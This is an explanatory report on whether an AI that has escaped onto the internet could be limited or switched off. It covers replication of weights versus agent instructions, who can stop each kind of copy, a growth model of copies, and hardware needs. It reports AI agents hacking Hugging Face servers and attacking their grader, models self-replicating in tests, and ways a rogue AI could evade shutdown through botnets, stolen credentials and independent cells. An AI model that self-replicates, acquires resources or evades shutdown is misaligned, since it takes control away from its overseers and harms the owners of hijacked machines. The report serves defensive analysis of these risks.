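# Limiting and shutting down an AI that has reached the internet

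## What does a running AI need, and who can switch it off?

An AI model is software and does nothing unless a computer runs it, so stopping an AI means stopping the computers it runs on. How hard that is depends on who owns them, how many there are, and whether the owners know what is running on them. This became a practical question in 2026, after AI systems being tested broke into computers belonging to outside organisations. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Constraining a system means denying it the hardware, money and accounts it would need to spread, while stopping it means ending the copies that are already running.

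### Models, weights and agents

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output is good enough to use. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model, a process called inference. The computer passes the input text through a long series of multiplications with the weights to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, then repeats the process for the next token. Most operators use accelerators, chips (usually GPUs) that do many of these multiplications at once. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic more slowly. A finished model needs no further training to keep working, so cutting a runaway system off from the large facilities where developers train models would not stop it.

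Some developers keep the weights to themselves. Anthropic, for instance, runs its Claude models on systems it oversees, so it can notice misuse and ban an account. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it where the developer can't see it or switch it off. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

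A model by itself only produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. A small program sends the model a task, the model replies with a command, and the program executes the command and sends back the result, repeating until the task is done. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* lists reading email, browsing, writing code and operating other software among the things agents do this way with little human involvement. The program and the model can run on different machines.

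### What a copy cannot do without

Any running copy needs electricity and hardware with enough memory to hold the weights. It also needs a network connection to act on anything beyond its own machine. Researchers at the security company Symantec write that "running a model always costs someone money," either in processing time or in fees to the company that runs the model.

The hardware and money an agent needs can come from someone other than whoever directs it. In the summer of 2026, Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server, and attackers sent it the complete instructions for their hacking agent, expecting a real model to carry them out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the agent was supposed to scan the internet for targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software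 that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. The decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them attempts to use stolen API keys (the passwords that give a program access to a paid model). People were behind this agent, so it was not a rogue AI, meaning a system acting outside human control. But the case shows that an agent can work without its own hardware or budget if it finds a victim who has both. Stolen access also gets around the account bans that model providers normally use to stop abuse.

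An AI could cover its running costs by stealing or by earning money. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* cites a paper by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley on what an agent would need to sustain itself with no human involved. It would have to earn revenue, hold the money in a wallet to which it has the keys, buy its own compute (processing capacity), and replicate so as to persist. ITWeb argues that each of these can already be bought, and that what remains is a matter of procurement rather than research. That may understate the difficulty, because one agent would have to keep all four going for months, and agents' earnings are hard to judge. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay on agents that copy themselves, found experiments in which agents covered their own costs, but also found that many failed and that hype was difficult to tell from results.

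### Copying the instructions or copying the model

How much data an AI has to move to "copy itself" depends on which part of it is being copied. *Personality Self-Replicators* uses the example of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that set out each agent's character and aims. Each agent uses someone else's model over the network.

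The essay describes a harmless case. Alice creates an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login at a cloud company to rent a server, downloads the OpenClaw program onto it, copies its own text files across and starts the program. Two agents now run with the same instructions, and no weights have moved. The case becomes worrying when no human is watching any more, or when the agent pays for the next server itself.

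Replicating a model means moving the weights. The essay puts a model of 500 billion parameters (individual weights) at about a terabyte, roughly twenty million times the size of BobClaw's files. Over a slow home connection of ten megabits a second, a megabyte of text takes about a second to upload, and a terabyte would take a little over nine days. On the ten-gigabit links common in data centres, the same terabyte would take less than a quarter of an hour, so size alone is a weak barrier. The obstacles there are the developer's security and the difficulty of finding hardware at the other end that can run the model.

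Replicated instructions are easy to spread but can't do anything without a model to call. A replicated model is hard to move and expensive to host, but once running, it doesn't need any provider's permission. The essay considers replicating instructions much less dangerous and likely to happen sooner. Part of its reasoning is that a model able to steal and rehost its own weights would have to be so capable that an AI takeover would be a real risk.

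A study that Anthropic published in October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that last step. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the study's experiments suggest models with fewer than 30 billion parameters may be months away from replicating on poorly secured household devices. These models, which are far from the frontier, could manage the individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, so the prediction has not yet come true. If it does, the first models to replicate themselves will be small and fairly weak.

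### Where the model runs decides who can stop it

**On the developer's servers.** An agent can act on the internet while its model runs on machines that the developer controls. The developer can stop the agent by ending the process, although programs that it left running on other machines may carry on. A victim of the agent's actions can lock it out of the victim's systems but cannot shut it down. To stop the agent, the developer must know that something is wrong, identify which of its many runs is responsible, and still control the machines. Developers have been slow to detect problems. According to ITWeb, OpenAI did not begin shutting down the agents that attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that, across the incidents public by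 early August, detection took at least several days and in some cases weeks or months.

**Some agents, such as BobClaw, use a hosted model service.** A provider runs the model, while the agent's instructions and memory can move from server to server. Two companies can therefore stop the agent, but each sees only part of it. The company that rents out the server can delete that server if it knows which one the agent is using. The model provider can cancel the agent's key or refuse its requests if it can recognise them among all the others it handles. Payment companies can cut off the agent's money if they can tell which account it uses.

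None of these actions is difficult in itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* names noticing as the first obstacle: unless the agent does visible harm, it looks like any other web application that makes calls to a language model. The essay goes on to list ways around each company. An agent can switch to another provider, or break its requests into pieces that look innocent one by one, and it could in principle move to a peer-to-peer hosting network where no single company rents out the machines. (The one such project the essay examined, Moltbunker, looked to its author like a probable cryptocurrency scam.)

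A model provider's refusal matters more when the agent has few alternatives. An agent that loses access to its model can't work out how to find a new one, because it relied on that model to reason. Its loop program must already contain a fallback, or another copy must help it. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models worked as long-running agents in March 2026, which left a small number of providers in a strong position. That position has probably weakened since. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, claims that its open-weight Kimi K3 beats some leading closed models on certain software tasks, and any company with the hardware can rent out access to an open-weight model. The exposed servers that Symantec's attackers were hunting for complicate this further, because their owners don't know they are acting as providers.

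An AI may run as a **self-hosted copy**, with its weights on hardware that neither the developer nor a model provider controls. The developer then can't end the process, and there is no account to ban. The machine's owner can switch it off or wipe it, and a data-centre company can do the same to machines it rents out. An internet provider can disconnect the machine, which leaves the model running but without internet access. All of them must first learn that the machine hosts a copy, and ending the AI altogether requires finding every such machine. If the model is open-weight, finding its file on a disk doesn't show that the machine hosts the escaped AI, because many people run the same file for ordinary purposes, so the evidence has to come from what the copy does.

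No one has publicly shown a self-hosted copy of an AI spreading on its own through real households. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own study, where the most complete result came from emulated devices with an unsecured entry point.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escaping

Press reports in 2026 used "escaped", "rogue" and "broke out" for quite different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. According to Sourbut, the first two have already happened, while the other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

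Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody's computer, by technical means or by trickery. Sourbut points out that criminals do this every day, at a cost he puts in the trillions of dollars a year, and that the world largely copes. An AI that breaks in adds to this existing problem. Breaking out ordinarily means getting past the barriers of an environment meant to confine the system, and it has been rarer than headlines suggested. Of the incidents Transformer reviewed in August, only the Hugging Face attack involved breaking out. In the others, the models already had internet access. In some cases an outside testing firm had granted it by mistake, and in one the UK's AI Security Institute had granted it on purpose to see what the models would do.

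The agents in the Hugging Face attack broke out of their test environment and into another company's systems, but their model was still running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could shut it down. "Full escape" appears to mean that the AI has become a self-hosted copy, which the developer can no longer shut down this way. "Insider infiltration" suggests a system that abuses access an organisation has willingly given it. Shutting that system down would be awkward because the people with the authority to do it would be relying on it for their own work.

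### Two meanings of "distributed"

People often say that an AI spread over many machines would be impossible to switch off. Whether that follows depends on what is spread.

One copy of an AI can be spread over several machines. Anthropic's study did this with a model of 26 billion parameters, which was too large to fit on a single Android television box. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the team used fifteen boxes at about 55 dollars each, with two of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, on each box. Each token has to pass through all the layers before the next one can begin, and the model produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a reply of 300 words takes around a quarter of an hour. Splitting a model this way also makes it more fragile, because if any one of the boxes is unplugged, the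 model produces nothing until another machine takes over the missing layers.

If each of a thousand machines runs a complete, independent copy of the AI, unplugging one leaves the other 999 running as before.

The two can also occur together. Anthropic modelled a large outbreak on Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under someone else's control) of more than two million devices, mostly television boxes. Centrum.cz reports the estimate that a botnet of similar size could hold about 133,000 copies of the AI, with at most the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, a widely used data-centre accelerator. Two million divided by fifteen is about 133,000, so the figure seems to assume that each copy runs on its own group of fifteen boxes. An owner who unplugs one box would then stop a whole copy, but the botnet would lose less than a thousandth of one per cent of its copies.

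However, some AIs are more independent than others. If ten thousand copies of BobClaw were running on ten thousand rented servers, the hosting companies would have to find and delete them one at a time. But if all the copies called the same model provider, that provider could cut them off at once, as long as it could recognise their requests. Self-hosted copies don't depend on a shared provider, which is why Anthropic warns that there would be no central point at which to switch them off.

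## Why might limits on resources fail to hold software?

### How scarcity restrains people and firms

Authorities often stop people without attacking them directly, by cutting off something they need. A besieged town gives up when the food runs out. A company whose bank closes its account can't pay wages, and most of its staff will leave within a month or two. It also needs premises and a legal identity to sign contracts, so landlords and licensing offices can put pressure on it too. These methods work because the needs are continuous, so each week without income makes it harder to carry on, and because people are slow to replace. A firm that loses its engineers needs months to hire others and may never recover what the old ones knew.

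Software shares some of these weaknesses. Without electricity or hardware, a running copy of an AI stops far sooner than a person does without food. The law doesn't treat an AI as a person, so it can't open a bank account or rent an office in its own name. But it doesn't need wages or a particular building, copying its file also copies its skills, and the threat of prison doesn't deter it. It can also get around its lack of legal standing by using a human accomplice, a shell company or a stolen identity.

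### Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

Limits on resources matter only if an AI would try to get more than people gave it. The best-known argument that it would comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who imagined a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

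*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk, describes a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve that goal. If someone turns it off, it can't play any more chess, so being off is a terrible outcome by its own measure. More hardware and energy would help it play more or better chess. Its goal doesn't include the interests of the people who own the hardware, so harm to them doesn't count against taking it. None of this requires the robot to be greedy or afraid of death.

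The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and self-preservation, help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much larger audience.

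Bostrom thinks a machine would have reasons to keep gathering resources even without the motives that drive people to do so, which are bodily needs and, beyond those, mostly comfort and status. It could use extra computers to run faster or for longer, and put spare resources into backups and defences. Even an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check over and over that it really had made 32. It would stop only if it had something better to do or if the checking had some drawback.

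Bostrom also says that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't do it easily, or for one with rivals as strong as itself. This matters for present-day systems, because an agent that has to hack or earn its way onto each new server fits that description better than the all-powerful superintelligence he mostly had in mind. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments that AI will seek power. One difficulty is that something can be useful for nearly every goal and still not be worth pursuing. Most adults would do better at almost everything if they were cleverer, yet few spend much time trying to become so. Omohundro also made his claim conditional, expecting these tendencies, which he called "drives", in any advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them.

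The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives the argument some support. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, during an internal test of hacking skills, used exposed credentials and security flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, said they also tried to break into the system grading them. So the agents took over other people's machines during a test that had nothing to do with survival or growth.

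Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doesn't consider this behavior rogue. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), he argues that the agents did what their training had taught them to do, in a test environment with very lax security. He may well be right, but that doesn't do much to rebut Omohundro, whose chess robot also only pursues the goal its builders gave it.

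### Five claims behind the argument

Suppose an AI tries to get more resources and people try to stop it. The argument that they will fail combines five claims, each with its own weak point.

Training a skilled worker takes years, while copying a file that contains the same skill takes minutes or hours. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so an agent may have little reason to protect any one machine. Lost copies are easy to replace, but the available hardware still limits how many can run at once, because each needs its own memory and processor time. A thousand running copies need about a thousand times as much of both as one.

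An AI can also trade one resource for another. It can rent compute with money, use compute to do work that earns money, and may get either with a stolen password. If someone freezes its wallet but leaves its servers running, it can use them to earn more. The AI is vulnerable when it makes these trades, because they usually go through a business that can refuse them, such as a cloud company or a currency exchange. In a 2024 online debate on the subject, one participant thought it would be hard to stop AI agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute with the proceeds.

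An agent that steals resources can avoid prices and identity checks. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's website, lists theft and manipulation alongside trade as ways in which such systems would take resources from others. Even weak machines can be worth stealing. Mirai, a botnet that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, showed that routers and cameras were useful to attackers. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, recalls in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that experts had once thought otherwise. However, the owner of a stolen device may notice that it is slow and reset it, or the manufacturer may close the security hole in every device of that type at once. The agent would also be limited to badly defended machines, which are rarely the best hardware for running a large model.

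A copy of an AI can wait out a shortage, because a copy that isn't running uses no electricity and its file can sit on a disk for years. A siege works by making people hungry, so it is much less effective against something that can stop needing anything. But a waiting copy does nothing, and it can't start itself. Another copy has to start it, or a timer on a machine that is still on. While it waits, hosting companies delete the disks of customers who stop paying, passwords expire, and owners repair the security holes that the AI was relying on. An agent like BobClaw, which depends on a hosted model, might start up again after a year and get no response from its provider.

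Finally, an AI can get around a ban by finding one seller who ignores it. Suppose a thousand companies rent out accelerators, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of enforcing the rules without a lapse. If lapses are independent, the chance that all thousand comply is only about 37 per cent. Real enforcement has been much looser. Another participant in the 2024 debate mentioned renting three servers, each with eight H100 accelerators, the week before, without any identity check. Still, one careless seller has a limited number of machines, and a rush of unusual customers might attract attention.

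If all five claims are right, no restriction can guarantee that an AI gets no resources. Restrictions may still keep the amount small, and how much that helps depends on how quickly copies of the AI appear and disappear.

### When the number of copies grows

A simple model from population biology makes this more precise. Suppose N copies are running, each copy produces b new copies per day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of d per copy per day. N then changes at a rate of (b − d)N per day, so N₀ initial copies become N₀ × e^((b − d)t) after t days. The population grows only if b is larger than d, which is the growth condition.

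With b = 0.10, each copy makes a new one every ten days on average. With d = 0.05, a copy survives for an average of 20 days, long enough to make two successors. The population doubles about every 14 days (ln 2 / 0.05). The table compares this case with others. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured b or d for an AI loose on the real internet.

| New copies per copy per day (b) | Removals per copy per day (d) | Copies at the start | Result |
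|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 100 | About 2,000 copies after 60 days |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | Stays at about 100 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 10,000 | Down to about one copy after 184 days |
| 0 | 0.05 | 10,000 | Down to about one copy after 184 days |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | Stays at 10,000 |

Limits on resources act mainly on b, the copying rate. If suppliers check their customers and owners secure their devices, each copy takes longer to find its next machine. Halving b from 0.10 to 0.05 stops the growth but leaves the same number of copies running. Even blocking all new copies doesn't reduce that number unless someone is also removing the old ones. Shutdown acts on d, the removal rate. Tripling d from 0.05 to 0.15 while copying continues at 0.10 shrinks the population as fast as stopping all copying and leaving d at 0.05.

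Scarce hardware also limits the number of copies. Suppose the AI can reach only 10,000 suitable machines, and copying slows in proportion to the share already occupied. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.05, the population levels off at 5,000 copies, when half the machines are full. If defenders secure half of the machines, it levels off at 2,500. That could greatly reduce the harm the AI can do, but the AI would still be running.

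Money is a partial exception to this division. Cutting off a copy's money lowers b, and it also raises d if the copy runs on a rented server, because the hosting company will switch it off when it can no longer pay the bill. It doesn't raise d for a copy on a hijacked television box, which has no bill to pay.

In this model, the population grows much larger if removals start late. While nobody has noticed the copies, d is close to zero and the population grows at almost the full rate b. At b = 0.10, 100 copies would become about 40,000 in 60 days if there were enough hardware for them, compared with 2,000 if removals had begun on the first day.

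The formula treats N as a smooth quantity, so it is less reliable at the end of a clean-up, when each of the last few copies either survives or doesn't. If defenders relax too early and the rates return to 0.10 and 0.05, someone may still remove a single missed copy before it reproduces. By the standard result for this kind of process, the copy and all its descendants die out with probability d/b, here one half. With ten missed copies, a new outbreak is almost certain, since the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand.

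In practice, b and d wouldn't stay constant. Copies would take over the easiest machines first, so b should fall over time. Defenders would find the most conspicuous copies first, so d should fall too, and clearing self-hosted copies would probably take longer than 184 days. Clearing agents that all depend on one model provider could take far less time.

Anthropic's October study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), suggests that an AI spreading across cheap household devices could double its number of copies in days. If doubling took five days without any removals, the copying rate b would be about 0.14 per day, and defenders would have to remove copies at that rate to keep the number steady. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that parts of the copying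 process could take days on such weak hardware. The network would spread more slowly than some ordinary malware, but it could keep growing as long as new infections outpaced removals.

### Would such an AI be hard to eliminate?

In the 2024 debate, Hjalmar Wijk argued that AI agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk is a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The podcast host Robert Wiblin names him as one of the leaders of METR's 2026 study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them.

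He started from agents that already had money and asked what could still stop them. They would need to get AI chips, set them up and avoid whoever was hunting them. They could recruit people to buy the chips in shops, use intermediaries to take delivery of online orders, or set up fake AI start-ups. They could then house the chips with data-centre operators who ask few questions, or in ordinary office buildings, where one installation wouldn't draw enough power to stand out. If some countries tightened their rules, the agents could turn to other countries.

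In the most important part of his argument, Wijk imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each handling its own security, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest. This keeps d low in the growth condition. He compared the cells to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often been very hard to eliminate even when governments spent heavily to do so.

One weakness of the comparison is that copies of a model are nearly identical, unlike the members of a human network. The copies are likely to make the same mistakes, so a method that catches one cell may catch many. Wijk partly allowed for this by assuming that each cell had enough labour to work out its own distinct security. The human recruits are also a weak point, because they can talk to the police. One critic in the debate also objected that the more work the agents do, the easier they are to detect.

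Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News in September 2026 that an AI could move to hardware outside its developer's control, where "they can't unplug you." He said the AI would either pay for the service itself or run on a service paid for by people who didn't know it was there.

Taken literally, that goes too far, since a cloud company can cut off even a paying customer. Aguirre's stronger point is that whoever hosts the AI elsewhere would have less reason to check on it than its developer. A developer monitors its own models, at least in principle. A cloud company sees a customer who pays on time, and the owner of a hijacked machine may notice nothing.

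In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the idea of an AI popping up in one country after another completely unrealistic. He argued that the smartest current models need massive data centres, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. He added that he would find the fear more realistic if there were at least theoretical evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. Anthropic's study, published the following month, provided some evidence of this, though for much smaller models than those he described. His point about hardware may still hold for the smartest models, while weaker ones can run on more of the world's computers.

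The study didn't settle the dispute. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the study an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver is more worried, because an AI could improvise new ways of hijacking devices.

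Wijk stressed that an AI can be hard to eliminate without being very dangerous. He did not claim that rogue agents could get hold of even 5 per cent of the world's accelerators, and he expected their position to worsen as producers handled new chips more carefully. He thought they would probably need much greater abilities, far more resources, or an existing role somewhere important, such as the military, to take over or do great damage. He also didn't think the threat of fairly dim agents copying themselves into a massive disaster deserved most of the field's attention.

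In his September 2026 essay, as quoted by IBTimes UK, Amodei warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. He put the possible losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That period starts in March 2027, so events haven't tested the forecast yet. The hardware limits Wijk describes are a good reason to doubt that a rogue AI could outthink the companies and governments chasing it, but they are less reassuring about simple disruption. The Mirai botnet had no intelligence at all, yet according to Engadget it knocked Amazon, PayPal and Twitter offline for many users.

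### Is sustained autonomous operation still out of reach?

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concluded that current AI systems could not cause a loss of control. The report is a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control more strictly than the United Nations panel does: regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. To cause this, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. The tendency could come from a flaw in training or from a person instructing the AI to escape control.

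The report found that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also couldn't reliably replicate, partly because they failed the identity checks that cloud companies require. In at least one laboratory study, a model had copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server, but Bengio and colleagues considered this far short of surviving real attempts to remove it.

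Some of this evidence was already old. The report illustrated replication skills with test results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which date from early 2025 and 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a wider group of models on the separate skills that replication needs, and found that the best of them did well at obtaining compute but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Bengio and colleagues themselves noted that the length of the tasks that agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

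Parts of the finding are now out of date. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got past their developer's barriers. They also used stolen credentials successfully, which shows the limits of identity checks, and an intruder on someone else's machine never has to pass those checks. In October, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, but it is larger than the ones they had in mind for household devices. The smaller models still struggled with the full sequence, but Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

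Outside experts broadly agree that self-replicating AI models are coming, but disagree about when and how much they will matter. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry in the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic might know more than he does. Bailey also expects to see self-replicating models, but doubts that Anthropic's tests convincingly showed that an AI can adapt to new devices. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to do some work for each new type of chip. He thinks AI would take over that work, so attacks would need less human work but would not be new. That would still matter for the growth condition, because attacks that need less work raise b.

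An AI may also be able to spread without the kind of autonomy that the February report described. A population of copies can keep spreading if enough of them finish one task, making another working copy, before someone removes them, so no single agent has to follow a plan for months. Mistakes slow the spread but don't necessarily stop it. If copying takes ten steps and each succeeds nine times out of ten, about a third of attempts succeed, and a copy that fails can often try again. The 2026 evidence doesn't show how quickly real owners, manufacturers and internet providers would find and remove self-hosted copies, since OpenAI could end its agents' processes on its own machines and the test network was simplified.

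## How much hardware does a copy need, and can that hardware be controlled?

A self-hosted copy can run only on a machine with enough memory for its weights, so the model's size determines how many of the world's computers could host it. Governments, chipmakers and researchers have proposed ways to track or switch off the most powerful of those computers. They meant these proposals to address chip smuggling and the training of dangerous models, and training takes far more chips than running one copy.

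### The memory a copy needs

The memory needed to run a model is roughly:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Operators can choose how precisely to store each parameter. Newly trained models are commonly stored at sixteen bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Rounding the parameters to eight or four bits, called quantisation, saves space but reduces quality somewhat.

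Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is an example of a large model that anyone can download. It has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026), and the company published its weights on 29 October 2026, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table compares it with its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, and with a model of 30 billion parameters, about the upper limit for household devices in Anthropic's October study. The table counts only the weights and assumes accelerators with 80 GB of memory, as on a standard H100.

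| Model and precision | Size of weights | 80 GB accelerators | Transfer at 1 Gbit/s | Transfer at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, 16 bits | 2,100 GB | 27 | 4.7 hours | 47 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, 8 bits | 1,050 GB | 14 | 2.3 hours | 23 hours |
| Mistral Large 4, 4 bits | 525 GB | 7 | 70 minutes | 12 hours |
| Mistral Large 3, 4 bits | 338 GB | 5 | 45 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 30-billion-parameter model, 4 bits | 15 GB | 1 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |

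Servers usually hold eight accelerators. At four bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 fits on one server with 640 GB of accelerator memory, leaving 115 GB free. In practice the margin is smaller, because four-bit files also store scaling factors for small groups of parameters. In Nvidia's four-bit format, these factors raise the average to about 4.5 bits per parameter and the file size to about 590 GB.

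Most of the remaining memory holds the model's record of the text it is working on. For every token, the model stores intermediate results to avoid recalculating them. If a model stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each of 60 layers, every token takes about a quarter of a megabyte, and a history of 100,000 tokens takes about 25 GB. An agent on a server with little spare memory would have to summarise its history often and would lose details each time.

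Newer accelerators have more memory. According to Stanciuc, the compressed version of Mistral Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, half the number in a typical server.

This weakens the objection from John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist, that the smartest models need massive data centres. Developers need data centres that size to train a model and to serve millions of customers at once, but a single copy of a trillion-parameter model needs one server. Thickstun may still be right about the best closed models, whose developers don't publish their size. But Mistral Large 4 is probably capable enough to be worrying. In Mistral's own tests, it scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which measures how well agents write and run code at a command line, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 40 per cent. An earlier model in the same series, GLM-5.2, completed the whole replication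 process in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests.

A copy might not even need accelerators. Mistral Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model made up of many smaller networks, only a few of which process each token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, each step uses four of its 128 experts, plus one that is always on. Only 52 billion parameters are active at a time. This doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts, but it greatly reduces the work. At four bits per parameter, the computer has to read about 26 GB of weights per token. An ordinary server with 768 GB of main memory, reading 400 GB a second, could in theory produce up to 15 tokens a second without an accelerator. It would be much slower at reading long documents, which requires more arithmetic, so an agent that reads a lot would spend much of its time waiting.

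If a 70-minute transfer were the only delay, each copy could make about 20 new ones a day, compared with one every ten days in the earlier illustration of the growth condition. But finding a suitable machine and getting access to it would take much longer than transferring the file. With an open-weight model, the new machine can download the file from a public website, so the first copy doesn't need to upload anything.

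### Why home computers make a poor substitute

An AI that can't get a large server could try to split one copy across many small machines. At four bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 would fit on ten home computers that each contributed about 53 GB of memory. Each computer would hold a tenth of the layers, do its part of the calculation and pass the result to the next.

The amount of data passed along is small, often tens of kilobytes per token, so even a slow connection has enough capacity. The difficulty is delay, because a message between two homes might take 50 milliseconds and each token requires ten such messages, including the one that returns the finished token to the first machine. That adds up to half a second per token, on top of computing time. The model can't start on the next token early, because each token depends on the one before. At two tokens a second, an agent that writes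 100,000 tokens during a task would spend about 14 hours on the writing alone.

Inside a server, accelerators usually split every layer among themselves and calculate their parts at the same time. This is fast because they exchange results within microseconds. It would be far too slow over the internet. In a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, delays of 50 milliseconds per exchange would add up to six seconds per token.

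Experiments have produced speeds in the range this arithmetic predicts. Petals, a system for sharing large models among volunteers' computers, ran BLOOM, a model of 176 billion parameters, on consumer GPUs at about one token a second, its developers reported in 2022. Anthropic's fifteen television boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second with a much smaller model. That is about 2.6 seconds per token, or 170 milliseconds for each box to compute its share and pass on the result.

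The network can recover much of its total output by working on many texts at once, which engineers call batching. While the second computer handles a token from one text, the first can start on a token from another, and each computer can process tokens from dozens of texts together. With 100 texts in progress at two tokens a second each, the ten home computers would produce 200 tokens a second, if they had enough processing power and enough memory for 100 separate histories. Each text would still grow at only two tokens a second. A divided copy could therefore do well at work that splits into independent pieces, such as writing thousands of fraudulent emails, but would do badly at a long chain of decisions that each depend on the last, such as getting around a defender who responds in real time.

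A technique called speculative decoding reduces the delay. A small model on one machine predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. If it accepts four tokens per pass on average, the ten computers produce eight tokens a second instead of two. The gain is smaller when the text is hard to predict.

Home computers are also unreliable. If each of the ten is switched on and connected 95 per cent of the time, all ten are available together only about 60 per cent of the time. Spare machines can replace those that drop out, but they need their share of the weights in advance. An AI would probably find it easier to run a smaller model that fits on one machine.

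### How many suitable machines exist?

No public register lists the world's accelerators, but there are certainly millions of them. A few large cloud companies and AI developers own most. The rest belong to neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out accelerators), governments, universities and ordinary businesses.

If there were ten million accelerators with at least 80 GB each, grouped in servers of eight, they could hold 1.25 million copies of Mistral Large 4 at four bits, one per server. A rogue AI with 1 per cent of the accelerators could run 12,500 copies. With 5 per cent, a share that Hjalmar Wijk declined to claim his rogue agents would get, it could run 62,500. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a small share of the accelerators could run many copies.

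Concentrated ownership helps the defenders. A company with a million accelerators has security staff and rents out its machines, so it would notice if many of them were in use but not bringing in revenue. Smaller owners are easier targets, especially those with one or two servers that nobody monitors at night. If such owners held a tenth of the ten million accelerators, and an AI could take over one in a hundred of their machines, it would have room for 1,250 copies. Defenders would have to remove each copy separately, working with an owner who might be hard to reach.

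Many more machines can run small models. Stored at four bits per parameter, a model of 30 billion parameters fits on a single gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and households own many such cards. Researchers have built a worm, described in the next section, whose model ran on one GPU. The security of the available machines and the model's ability limit a model of this size much more than the number of machines does.

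### A limit that weakens over time

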